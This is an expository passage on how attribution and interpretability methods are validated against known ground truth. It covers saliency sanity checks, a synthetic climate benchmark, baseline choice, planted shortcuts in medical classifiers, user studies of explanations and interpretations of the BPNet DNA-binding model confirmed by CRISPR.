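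## Tests of the tools in which the right answer is known

Several groups that built COVID-19 classifiers looked at saliency maps and noticed no shortcuts. They could only compare the maps with their expectations, because nobody knew which pixels the networks used. If a map highlights cloudy patches in the lungs, the network may rely on those patches, or the tool may highlight cloudy patches in any X-ray regardless of what the network uses. A radiologist would find the map convincing either way, so the radiologist's approval is weak evidence that the map is right. A map that looks absurd may also be accurate because the model itself is bad, and an expert who blames the tool will miss the model's fault.

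Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, give the example of a map that highlights a cat's ears and nose, which makes sense to a person but doesn't prove that the network based its answer on them. Some researchers check a map by deleting the highlighted pixels and measuring how fast the network's performance drops. This can show that one tool is better than another, but even the better tool may have missed the most important pixels.

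To test interpretability tools, researchers set up cases in which they already know the right answer. They can erase what a network has learned, generate data from a formula they chose, or plant a fault in a model.

### Scrambling a network's weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tests which saliency methods do more than outline the picture. An edge detector, a simple program that outlines sharp changes in an image, uses no trained model, yet its outline of a bird looks much like a saliency map from a network that recognises birds. The researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and drew the maps again. This erases everything the network learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change a lot.

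They scrambled the layers one after another, starting at the output. For their largest network, which recognises objects in photographs, this took 17 steps. The methods behaved very differently:

- The plain gradient passed, and so did GradCAM, which draws a coarse heat map from the network's last layer of image features.
- Guided Backprop failed. It computes a gradient but discards negative values at each layer on the way back to the pixels. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random.
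- Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the Guided Backprop and GradCAM maps together, also failed.
- Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input gave mixed results. The signs of their attributions became random almost immediately, but the outline of the bird was still visible after many layers had gone.

The outline remains visible because these last two methods multiply a gradient by the pixel's value (or its difference from a baseline, which is usually zero). Suppose four pixels across a handwritten digit have the values 0, 0.9, 1 and 0, where 0 is the background. A scrambled network might have the gradients 3, −2, 1 and −4 at these pixels. The products are 0, −1.8, 1 and 0. Only the ink pixels get a nonzero attribution, so the digit shows up even though the gradients are meaningless. Software often displays absolute values, which also hides the random signs.

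In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained new networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of the wrong labels and did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backprop still marked most of a digit as evidence for the network's answer. The researchers thought an analyst could easily mistake the Integrated Gradients maps from such a network for legitimate ones.

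### Disputes over the scrambling test

Later researchers accepted that a useful map must depend on the model, but disagreed about whether the test measures this fairly. One complaint is about how the test treats the signs of attributions. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, cite work in which Integrated Gradients passes once the comparison separates positive from negative attributions.

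Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attribute the match between the maps of random and trained networks to the choice of task. An image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so even a random network may respond mostly to the ink. The correct map for a trained network also highlights the ink, so the two maps can match even if the method works.

Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the correct map would differ between a trained and an untrained network. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The untrained network's maps highlighted both halves. After training, both the plain gradient and Guided Backprop highlighted only the espresso. So Guided Backprop can depend on what a network has learned, and Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the scrambling test gives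 no reason to prefer the plain gradient.

Binder and colleagues found a flaw in the scoring. The usual score is structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look, and a tool passes if its maps before and after scrambling have a low similarity. But two maps of random noise also have a similarity close to zero, so a tool that produced new noise every time, regardless of the network, would get an excellent score. The scoring therefore favours the plain gradient, whose maps are noisy. When Binder and colleagues instead covered parts of the image and checked whether the output changed as the maps implied, Guided Backprop clearly beat the plain gradient, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients.

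They also argue that a good map shouldn't change completely when only the top layers are randomized. If the intact lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the layers above can't respond to it either, so the map should still show the grass as unimportant. Some networks have connections that skip layers, so randomizing one layer can leave their output largely the same.

These objections undermine the test as a way of ranking methods, but an expert can still use it to check a particular map. If a trained network and a fully scrambled one produce the same map for an X-ray, that map can't show what the trained network learned, whether the fault lies in the method or the image. If the maps differ, the expert has ruled out only one kind of failure. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) scrambles a new image classifier and takes the low similarity between the maps as a sign that the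 highlighted regions are what the model "sees", but the noise result shows why that doesn't follow. Researchers can apply the same control to sparse autoencoders by training one on an untrained network for comparison.

### A synthetic climate with known contributions

Scrambling shows what a map should not look like, but not what it should look like, so Mamalakis and colleagues built an artificial version of the real problem of predicting a region's climate from sea surface temperatures around the world.

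They divided the oceans into 458 cells, each 10 degrees by 10 degrees, and generated a million random maps of how far each cell was above or below its normal temperature. Neighbouring cells tended to be warm or cold together, as in real observations. They then calculated an output for each map:

y = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈)

Here xᵢ is the difference between cell i's temperature and its normal temperature. Each Cᵢ is a line with five bends and randomly chosen slopes, with similar slopes for neighbouring cells. Every line passes through zero, so a cell at its normal temperature contributes nothing. If the baseline is a normal temperature everywhere, the true attribution for cell i is Cᵢ(xᵢ).

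The researchers trained a neural network on 900,000 of the maps, without giving it the formula. On the other 100,000, it explained slightly more than 99% of the variation in the output, compared with 65% for a linear regression. This accuracy matters because the true attributions come from the formula, not from the network. The more closely the network matches the formula, the more confident the researchers can be that an error in an attribution map comes from the tool.

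They scored each tool by the correlation between its heat map and the true one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship:

| Method | How it works | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the output at the actual temperature | Near 0 |
| SmoothGrad | Average slope over slightly altered maps | Near 0 |
| Gradient × Input | Slope multiplied by the temperature difference | About 0.8 |
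| Integrated Gradients | Average slope on the way from the baseline, multiplied by the difference | About 0.8 |
| Occlusion | Change in output when one cell is set to zero | About 0.8 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, z rule | Output passed back through the layers and divided among each unit's inputs | About 0.8 |

The gradient scored badly because it measures how sensitive the output is to a cell, not how much the cell contributed. Suppose the output rises by 2 for each degree of warming in some cell. The cell contributes +2 if it is 1 degree warmer than normal and −2 if it is 1 degree colder, but the gradient is 2 in both cases.

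Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether attributions predict how the output changes when an input changes, and sometimes found the ranking reversed. An expert who picks a method because it scored best on a benchmark therefore has to check what that benchmark measured.

The benchmark also exposed a fault that experts had overlooked. A popular version of layer-wise relevance propagation, the α1β0 rule, counts only positive contributions at each layer, so every cell gets the same sign as the prediction. In one example, it marked the whole Atlantic as raising the output when the Atlantic was lowering it. Without the true map for comparison, a climate scientist could have come up with a physical explanation for the error.

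Agreement among the four best methods is less reassuring than it looks, because they would tend to make the same mistakes. All four amount to multiplying the input by some kind of gradient, and for this type of network Gradient × Input and the z rule are mathematically equivalent.

Mamalakis and colleagues also applied Gradient × Input to the linear regression, and the average correlation was only about 0.55. For a linear model with a zero baseline, Gradient × Input gives each cell's exact contribution. The low correlation therefore came from the regression's errors about the artificial climate, which a better tool could not have fixed.

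The formula makes attribution unusually easy, because no cell's effect depends on another cell. The refused loan applicant had 20 points that arose only from two problems together, but this formula has no such interactions. Real climates do, and climate scientists rarely have a million examples. A score of 0.8 here is therefore probably closer to a best case than to what a tool would achieve on real observations.

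### One temperature map, four baselines

The true attributions in the benchmark also depend on its baseline. In *Carefully choose the baseline*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) show how much this matters, using data from a climate model. They trained a network on 70 simulations of the years 1850 to 2100 to predict global temperature from one year's temperature map. The temperature it predicted was the average over all the simulations, which removes most of the natural variation between years. On ten other simulations, its average error was 0.068°C.

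For a simulated map of 2022, the network predicted 15.4°C. The researchers then attributed this prediction with four baselines:

| Baseline | Prediction for the baseline | Difference to divide | Regions with the largest attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0°C everywhere | About 0°C | +15.4°C | Mainly between 55°S and 55°N |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
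| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | Northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

With the first baseline, the map shows why the Earth is above freezing, which is mostly due to heat stored in the tropics and subtropics. Someone interested in global warming needs the second baseline. The Himalayas matter a great deal in the second map but little in the first, so a scientist who used the default baseline of zero could overlook them.

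Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP gave almost identical maps whenever they used the same baseline. Some apparent disagreements between methods may therefore come from differences in the software's default baselines. Gradient × Input, for instance, uses a baseline of zero unless someone modifies the method.

Unlike in the benchmark, the researchers in this study know only what the attributions must add up to, not how they should be spread over the globe. The polar regions got small attributions although they had warmed strongly. The researchers suggest that the network ignores these regions because their temperatures naturally vary so much. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it.

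Before the baseline study, the same researchers tested tools on convolutional networks, the usual type for images, in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022). They used synthetic shapes, for which the right answer was known, to check whether the tools can distinguish patterns that raise the output from patterns that lower it. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) cites Mamalakis and colleagues on baselines and draws on lessons like theirs to advise scientists. It recommends choosing the baseline deliberately, remembering that methods without a visible baseline still have one, and avoiding rules like α1β0 when the predicted quantity can be positive or negative. It also warns against treating accurate predictions as evidence that a network has learned realistic physics.

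### Looking for a fault nobody suspects

Unlike climate scientists, a hospital that buys an X-ray classifier may not know which question it wants an attribution to answer. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations would reveal a shortcut to someone who did not know it was there.

One task was to estimate children's bone age from hand X-rays. The researchers pasted a hospital tag onto the training X-rays of every child who had not reached puberty, so that a network could use the tag as a shortcut. In other versions, they added a pattern of stripes or blurred the background. They did the same with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

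Planting a shortcut doesn't guarantee that a network will use it. To check, the researchers took images that a network had placed in another category, added the tag, and measured how often the answer switched to the category linked to the tag. They classed a network as faulty if its answer switched more than 85% of the time, and as sound if none of the planted signals had this effect more than 10% of the time.

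They then tested four attribution methods, again using structural similarity, on which unrelated images score close to 0 and 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate. For tagged hand X-rays and a faulty network, the methods' maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 against an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. Maps from a sound network still scored 0.46 to 0.61 against the same ideal, so the methods partly highlighted the tag even when the network ignored it. A user who saw the tag highlighted could wrongly conclude that the network was faulty. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

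To test the case in which the user doesn't know about the tag, the researchers compared maps of untagged images from faulty and sound networks. If the maps are alike, they won't alert the user to the fault. On the hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.75 for Guided Backprop but only 0.35 to 0.39 for the other three methods, which is weak on the paper's own scale. The differences in those three methods' maps wouldn't help a user much, because the images contain no tag to highlight and the user normally has no sound copy of the network to compare with.

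*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) challenges the pessimistic conclusion, claiming in its subtitle that some explanations "may be effective" for detecting unknown shortcuts. It too evaluates tools by comparing explanations from faulty and sound models. This comparison is a fair way to measure whether explanations contain a trace of the fault, but it is unclear whether a person with only the faulty model could recognise that trace.

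Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which uses concept vectors to measure how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers named them, and it raised fewer false alarms than the attributions. But when they tried only medical concepts, the faulty network looked like a sound one. They also tested a tool that ranks training images by their influence on a prediction, which helped only if the user knew which images to inspect.

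The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to judge classifiers of dog breeds. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned a random group about possible shortcuts and told the rest nothing. The median ratings were:

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
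|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV still rated the faulty model lower than the sound one, at 3 versus 4. But a 3 is a neutral rating, and a hospital would be unlikely to cancel a purchase because of it.

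### Confirming a suspicion and making a discovery

The planted shortcuts suggest that these tools work best when an expert already suspects the shortcut, which is when they are needed least. Someone who suspects the hospital tag can paste it onto other X-rays and count how often the network's answer changes, as Adebayo and colleagues did to identify the faulty networks. This test gives better evidence than a heat map. A heat map would be most valuable for a shortcut that nobody has thought of, but the attributions did poorly in that case.

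Experts do sometimes discover faults they hadn't suspected. The doctors in the pneumonia project found the asthma rule by reading the model's rules, and the dermatologists who compared altered photographs noticed hair and pink skin without being told to look for them. The 2022 study tested neither readable models nor counterfactual images, so its result doesn't cover them. Both methods also had the experts look through everything the tool turned up, rather than judge whether a single picture seemed reasonable.

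The choice of images also matters. A tool can't highlight a tag that is missing from the picture, so an auditor should try to get images from every hospital that supplied training data. If the tool highlights the tag, the auditor can suspect that the model relies on it, then confirm or rule that out by pasting the tag onto other images. Researchers who plant hidden behaviours in language models also ask whether auditors can find a fault without a hint.

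### How data scientists read explanations

A faithful explanation doesn't help if its reader misunderstands it. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied how data scientists use SHAP and a generalised additive model like the one for pneumonia. They interviewed six people to find out which problems are common in everyday work with data. They then watched 11 data scientists try to uncover such problems with the tools, and surveyed 197 more.

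The data scientists often misread the tools' output and tended to trust the tools too much, as Jude (2020) notes in a summary of the study. They had trouble even with the additive model, whose curves are the model itself and so can't misrepresent what it computes. The scrambling test and the climate benchmark check whether an explanation is faithful, so they could not have caught this problem.

Experienced users may still have trouble with interpretability tools. *From Discovery to Adoption* (2023) reports interviews with 18 practitioners who worked with text data at a large technology company. Although their tasks differed, they had nearly identical difficulties, such as deciding what question to investigate and working with colleagues in other teams who had no standard way of using the tools. After a follow-up with seven practitioners, the researchers concluded that even self-described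 experts are "perpetual intermediates" who need regular training. All the participants worked for one company, and interviews can't measure how often people reach a wrong conclusion.

### Explanations in skin diagnosis

An experiment can measure that if the researchers know the right diagnosis and control when the AI is wrong. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical training to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles. Each person saw 12 photographs, and the AI was wrong about two of them. Everyone saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw a GradCAM heat map, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from a language model.

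With the AI's help, average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, depended on whether the AI was right:

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

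Written explanations did best in the last column because they made people more likely to follow the AI, whether or not it was right, and it was usually right. If the AI had been right only half the time and the effects per photograph had stayed the same, written explanations would have lowered accuracy by about 3.9 points, the worst result of any kind of explanation, and the bare answer would have lowered it by about 3.0.

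The written explanations were also almost bound to sound plausible, because a separate language model wrote them to support the label the network had given the photograph. In one case, the network mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and the text explained that one half of the mole didn't match the other. Asymmetry is a real sign of melanoma, so the explanation sounds like medical reasoning, but it gives no evidence of what the network relied on.

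Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming the skin disease themselves. Without help, their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time. The AI's suggestions raised this by 21.5 points. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the physicians did best with the AI's answer alone, gained least from the written explanations, and were not misled when the AI was wrong. Orson Xu, the lead author, told Zewe that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a non-expert may use the explanation to form an opinion.

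That may be right, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups can't be compared directly because they did different tasks. The physicians also started with only about one case in nine right, so bad advice from the AI couldn't make them much worse, whereas the non-experts started near 70%. The researchers recruited 320 medical students for the physicians' task, which allows a fairer test of whether expertise protects people.

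The timing of the AI's answer affected both groups. In half of the experimental conditions, people had to commit to a diagnosis before they saw the AI's answer, while in the others they saw the answer first. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its answer first did worse. Zewe reports that having users give their own diagnosis first, and then having the AI suggest other conditions to consider, may be more effective than writing them longer explanations.

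## How a model of DNA binding led to an experiment in cells

Biologists who interpret a model of DNA can test an attribution by experiment, whereas climate scientists can't warm one patch of the Pacific to test theirs. DNA is a long chain built from four chemical bases, written A, C, G and T. Biologists can change two bases in the chain in a living cell and measure what happens.

### Whether the spacing of motifs matters

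Transcription factors are proteins that attach to DNA and help switch genes on or off. Each one recognises a motif, a short sequence of bases. Many motifs lie in enhancers, stretches of DNA that control how active a gene is.

*Machine learning tools for deciphering the regulatory logic of enhancers* (2025) describes biologists' two main ideas about how motifs work together in an enhancer. In the enhanceosome model, the proteins cooperate closely and the motifs need an exact arrangement. Researchers know of only a few such cases, mostly in genes for immune signals. In the billboard model, the arrangement is flexible and each protein acts independently.

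When researchers rearranged enhancers in the laboratory, the arrangement seemed to matter, but searches of whole genomes had rarely found preferred distances between motifs. In *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*, Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network called BPNet to predict where proteins bind to DNA, then studied the network to find out which arrangements its predictions relied on.

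The data came from mouse embryonic stem cells and covered four transcription factors: Oct4, Sox2, Nanog and Klf4. The laboratory method, ChIP-nexus, fixes proteins to the DNA and pulls out one kind of protein together with the DNA fragments attached to it. An enzyme then digests each fragment from one end until it reaches the protein. The stopping points form a footprint that locates the protein with nearly single-base precision.

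The researchers found 147,974 regions, each 1,000 bases long, where at least one of the four proteins bound. They trained BPNet on about 60% of these and set aside whole chromosomes for tuning and testing. BPNet takes the 1,000 bases and predicts, for each protein, how many stopping points the region contains and how they are distributed along it. The network's first layer scans for patterns up to 25 bases wide, and nine more layers combine these over increasing distances.

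On the test chromosomes, BPNet predicted where in a region a protein binds strongly about as well as a repeat of the experiment did. It was worse at predicting the total amount of binding in a region, with a rank correlation of 0.62, compared with 0.94 between repeats.

### From scores for single bases to motifs

Avsec and colleagues used an attribution method called DeepLIFT to find out which bases BPNet relied on. DeepLIFT works back from the output through the layers and gives each base a contribution score. As with Shapley values, the scores add up to the difference between the model's prediction for the sequence and its prediction for a baseline. The baseline was an input of all zeros, which contains no bases. The researchers chose it because the scores it gave agreed best with simulated mutations, in which they changed bases in the input and reran BPNet.

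BPNet makes a separate prediction for each of 1,000 positions on both strands of the DNA, so every base could have 2,000 scores per protein. Avsec and colleagues reduced these to one score by taking a weighted sum, with more weight on positions where BPNet predicted more binding.

In a well-studied enhancer of the gene for Oct4, the high-scoring bases formed a motif that Oct4 and Sox2 bind side by side. Earlier experiments had found this motif at exactly that position. The same bases also scored fairly high for Nanog and Klf4, which suggested that one protein's motif could help another protein bind.

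There are too many scores across the 147,974 regions to read individually, so the next tool, TF-MoDISco, summarises them. It picks out short stretches that score higher than shuffled control sequences, then aligns them and groups similar ones. For each group, it calculates how often each base occurs at each position and how much each base contributed to the prediction on average.

TF-MoDISco found 51 motifs, but 18 were more than 40 bases long, far longer than a normal motif. Most of these matched known repeat elements, mainly retrotransposons, which are pieces of DNA that have copied themselves around the genome. The copies resemble one another along their whole length because they share an ancestor. The average of base frequencies therefore makes all 40 or more bases look important, while the average of contributions highlights only the short stretches that help a protein bind.

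Retrotransposons can also mislead searches for common distances between motifs. If an ancestral element had two motifs 50 bases apart, its thousands of copies will too, whether or not that distance has a function. Of the most common 1% of distances between motifs, 83% came from retrotransposons of viral origin. Avsec and colleagues conclude that a common fixed distance is not reliable evidence that the distance has a function.

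The other 33 motifs included near-duplicates, so the researchers selected 11 for further study. Two of the 11 belong to Zic3 and Esrrb, transcription factors that were not in the training data. When the researchers ran ChIP-nexus on these proteins, Zic3 left a strong footprint at its predicted sites, while the signal for Esrrb was more diffuse. Data from another laboratory also supported the motif map. In cells that had lost Oct4 or Sox2, regions where DNA accessibility changed contained more of BPNet's highly ranked motifs than of those from two standard motif-finding programs.

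### Simulated experiments on pairs of motifs

A list of motifs doesn't show whether the distance between them matters, so Avsec and colleagues ran experiments on BPNet itself to find out. They placed motif A in the middle of 128 random sequences and recorded the average predicted height of protein A's footprint. Then they added motif B at some distance and recorded the average predicted height at the same spot again. They repeated this for distances up to 160 bases.

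Motif B can also produce some signal at that spot by itself, which the researchers subtracted:

effect of B on A = (h_AB − (h_B − h₀)) / h_A

Each h is the predicted height at motif A: h_AB with both motifs, h_A with only A, h_B with only B, and h₀ with neither. Suppose the heights are 17 with both motifs, 10 with only A, 3 with only B, and 1 with neither. The effect is (17 − (3 − 1)) / 10 = 1.5, so motif B raises predicted binding at motif A by half.

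They also replaced one motif of a pair in real DNA sequences with random bases and checked whether predicted binding at the other motif fell. The effects were smaller but showed the same pattern. The researchers suggest that real motifs are often weaker than the ideal ones they inserted, and that other nearby motifs may make up for a lost one.

This work led to two hypotheses about Nanog, the first of which concerns the distance between motifs. A second Nanog motif, or a Sox2 motif, increased predicted Nanog binding most at distances that repeated about every 10.5 bases. The contribution scores around Nanog motifs rose and fell with the same period (10.5 ± 0.3 bases). The DNA helix makes a full turn every 10 to 11 bases, so motifs 21 bases apart are on the same side of it, and motifs 26 bases apart are on roughly opposite sides.

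The other hypothesis is that Sox2 helps Nanog bind but Nanog doesn't help Sox2. In the simulations, a Sox2 motif strengthened Nanog binding, especially within 35 bases, while a Nanog motif had no such effect on Sox2. There was already some sign of this in the measured data, where Nanog left faint, blurred footprints at Sox2 motifs but Sox2 left none at Nanog motifs.

The combined Oct4-Sox2 motif acted over a longer distance, strengthening the binding of other proteins up to 150 bases away. That is about the length of DNA in a nucleosome, a spool of proteins with 147 bases wrapped around it, according to *Low nucleosome occupancy is encoded around functional human transcription factor binding sites*. Oct4 and Sox2 can open up DNA that nucleosomes would otherwise cover, which would make room for the other proteins to bind.

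### Checks in the data and in living cells

Up to this point, both hypotheses were claims about the model. Avsec and colleagues trained five models on different subsets of the regions and found the same patterns each time, so the patterns are unlikely to have come from chance events in one training run. But all five models had the same design and used data from the same assay, so they could all have learned the same error.

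Avsec and colleagues next checked whether the genome itself contains the spacing. Distances between Nanog motifs clustered at multiples of about 10.5 bases, in every orientation, as did distances between Nanog and Sox2 motifs and between Nanog and Zic3 motifs. But this check isn't fully independent of BPNet, because the researchers used its contribution scores to locate the motifs. A Nanog motif with a partner at the favoured distance gets a higher score, so it is more likely to be located. Standard motif-finding programs did not reveal the spacing. The researchers attribute this to the weakness of those programs, which is plausible, since BPNet located more motifs with a measured footprint than the programs did.

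The ChIP-nexus data are stronger evidence because they were measured in cells. Across 8,930 pairs of Nanog motifs selected using BPNet, measured Nanog binding was higher on average when the motifs were a favoured distance apart.

Finally, the researchers tested the predictions by changing the DNA. They chose a region of mouse chromosome 10 with a Sox2 motif, a Nanog motif and periodic Nanog binding. They used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to change two bases in the Sox2 motif (TTG to AGG) in some cells and two bases in the Nanog motif (TGA to GGC) in others. For each edit, they grew three separate cell lines, each from a single edited cell, and measured binding again.

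| Edited motif | Sox2 binding | Nanog binding |
|---|---|---|
| Sox2 | Lost at the edited motif | Almost gone near the edited motif, reduced at the Nanog motif |
| Nanog | No noticeable change | Lost at the edited motif, reduced nearby |

These results match the predictions, including that Sox2 helps Nanog bind but not the reverse. At known enhancers elsewhere in the genome, binding was the same in edited and unedited cells, so the edits hadn't disturbed the cells in general. Chromosome 10 was part of the training data, so BPNet's accuracy on the unedited region is unsurprising, but the model had not been trained on the edited sequences.

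For this one region, the experiment supports the causal claim that the Sox2 motif helps Nanog bind in cells. BPNet's simulations suggest that the same holds across the genome, but the researchers edited only this region, which they had picked because it suited the test. They also measured only binding, not whether any gene became more or less active.

The evidence for the 10.5-base rhythm is less direct, because the edits destroyed motifs without moving them. Destroying the Nanog motif weakened the periodic binding around it, as BPNet had predicted, but that doesn't show that the distance between motifs matters. A more direct test would insert five bases between two motifs, which turns one to the opposite side of the helix, and then about five more to bring it back. If the hypothesis is right, Nanog binding should fall and then recover.

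### Two explanations for the rhythm

Even if the rhythm is real, BPNet can't show what causes it. Avsec and colleagues offered two physical explanations in 2021. One is that Nanog might touch its partner proteins, which would be easiest when they sit on the same side of the helix. Nanog and Sox2 are known to interact, and some proteins in viruses and bacteria cooperate in this way.

Alternatively, Nanog might bind DNA that is wrapped around the histone proteins of a nucleosome. One side of the helix then faces the histones and the other faces outwards, so an accessible spot recurs about every 10.5 bases. Some proteins related to Nanog bind this way.

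A period of this length is therefore weak evidence for contact between proteins. *Coupling between Sequence-Mediated Nucleosome Organization and Genome Evolution* (2021) describes how certain pairs of bases also recur about every 10.5 bases in DNA that readily forms nucleosomes. BPNet gave weight to A and T bases at regular intervals on either side of the Nanog motif. These bases could help the DNA bend around a nucleosome, but they could also be weak binding sites.

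An outward-facing site isn't always enough for binding either. *Molecular Mechanism of Nucleosome Recognition by the Pioneer Transcription Factor Sox* (2023) describes an experiment in which the Sox2 motif faced outwards at several places on a nucleosome, but Sox2 bound at only one type of position. Nanog may behave differently.

The CRISPR edits are consistent with more than one mechanism. Destroying the Sox2 motif could have removed a protein that Nanog touches, or it could have let a nucleosome cover the site. The two edited motifs are about 120 bases apart, and BPNet predicted the strongest effect within 35 bases, so direct contact between proteins at those motifs seems unlikely to be the whole explanation.

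Researchers have since used similar models on other cells. *Interpreting regulatory mechanisms of Hippo signaling through a deep learning sequence model* (2025) predicts the binding of proteins in a signalling pathway and finds that neighbouring motifs affect it. *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development* (2026) uses simulated changes to study combinations of motifs across human organs, and describes the sequence features its models learned as "likely causal". Simulating a change can't by itself establish that a feature is causal, because it only involves rerunning the model.

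### Scoring each base at each position

BPNet's contribution scores combine a base's effects on the whole region into one number, so they don't show where those effects occur. In *Positional interpretation of cis-regulatory code and nucleosome organization with deep learning models*, McAnany, Weilert and colleagues (2026) use a method called PISA, which gives every input base a separate score for each output position. The scores are approximate Shapley values, with shuffled copies of the sequence as baselines, so the usual sum rule holds separately at each output position (BPReveal documentation, *PISA*).

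A small example shows what the ordinary score can miss. Suppose a model predicts DNA accessibility at five positions from a sequence that contains two motifs. Motif X lowers accessibility at the middle position and raises it at the neighbouring ones, while motif Y raises it at all five.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif X | +1 | +1 | −4 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
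| Motif Y | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 | +10 |
| Prediction minus baseline | +3 | +3 | −2 | +3 | +3 | +10 |

The last column shows an ordinary score, which adds up the effects. Motif X scores zero, as if it had no effect on the model's output, although it causes the dip in the middle. PISA instead reports the five numbers separately.

McAnany and colleagues found that a sequence repeating the bases CA made a small dip in predicted accessibility in fruit fly embryos, with slightly raised shoulders on either side. In one enhancer, the repeat's ordinary score for total accessibility showed no signal. When the researchers replaced 712 such repeats with random bases in simulation, the dip flattened out but the total barely changed.

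PISA also shows how far a motif's influence extends. In stem cells, the Oct4-Sox2 motif affected Oct4 binding across about 150 bases, while Nanog motifs acted only locally. This is consistent with the idea that Oct4 and Sox2 open the DNA and Nanog then binds where it is accessible.

In the *Peer Review File* published with the paper, one reviewer objected that PISA was not a new attribution method because it only applies an existing one, DeepSHAP, to each output position without the usual summing. McAnany and colleagues agreed that the algorithm was "computationally trivial" but said that the idea and its biological uses were new. They removed the phrase "new interpretation tool". Reviewers also complained that many findings rested on a few striking examples, so the researchers checked 800 instances each of the Oct4-Sox2 and Nanog motifs.

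### Separating an enzyme's habits from biology

PISA was most useful for finding a bias in the training data. To map nucleosomes, biologists use an enzyme called MNase to digest the DNA between them, then sequence the remaining fragments. But MNase cuts more readily where there are many A and T bases. A model trained on the fragments will learn this bias along with the positions of the nucleosomes, and its predictions will look accurate because the test data were produced with the same enzyme. The X-ray classifiers that learned about hospital equipment had a similar problem.

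McAnany and colleagues trained a model on such data from yeast and plotted its PISA scores as a grid, with input bases along one side and output positions along the other. A strong band of scores lay close to the fragment ends, where a base affects cuts right next to it. An enzyme that cuts certain sequences more readily than others would produce this pattern.

The researchers separated the enzyme's preferences from effects on the nucleosome by comparing how each base affects the two ends of a fragment. A base that shifts a nucleosome should affect both ends equally, while a base that attracts the enzyme should affect only the end beside it. If a base near the left end scores +0.8 for that end and +0.3 for the right end, the shared 0.3 is its effect on the nucleosome and the remaining 0.5 is the enzyme's preference.

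They did this subtraction throughout the yeast genome, keeping only differences within 13 bases of a cut, and added up the results to get a map of the enzyme's preferences. They trained one model on that map and a second to predict what the first did not explain. As a control, they ran TF-MoDISco on the first model, and it found no transcription factor motifs.

The subtraction assumes that all nucleosomes protect about the same length of DNA. A reviewer pointed out that some nucleosomes are partly unwrapped, so the enzyme map could include some biological signal. The researchers retrained the enzyme model on regions where fragments had nearly uniform lengths and found no difference. They also varied the assumed distance of 179 bases between the two ends. When the distance was off by five bases or more, the enzyme model began to learn some biological signal, but the final nucleosome predictions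 remained good.

### What the corrected model found

Before the correction, the motifs that TF-MoDISco found reflected a mixture of biology and enzyme preferences that was hard to separate. Afterwards, it found mainly sequences that biologists already knew to affect nucleosomes, including the motifs of the proteins Abf1 and Reb1, a CGCG motif, and runs of A (polyA).

The corrected model did add information about where these motifs act and how far their effects extend. Abf1 and Reb1 motifs arranged the nucleosomes over about 750 bases, or four to five nucleosomes. Runs of A had much weaker effects, but the model located 12,791 of them, so their combined effect was substantial. Searching for the sequence alone would also return many false matches.

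McAnany and colleagues then simulated inserting a motif at every position in the yeast genome and recorded whether it disturbed the nucleosomes mostly to its left or to its right. At some points the direction flipped, as if a barrier blocked the effect. They found 4,498 such barriers and compared them with boundaries from Micro-C, a laboratory method that measures which parts of the folded DNA touch.

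Half of the Micro-C boundaries lay within 87 bases of a predicted barrier. If the barriers were scattered at random over yeast's roughly 12 million bases, only about 6 or 7% of boundaries would be that close. But this comparison exaggerates the match, because both barriers and boundaries tend to occur at the starts of genes and would lie near each other to some extent anyway.

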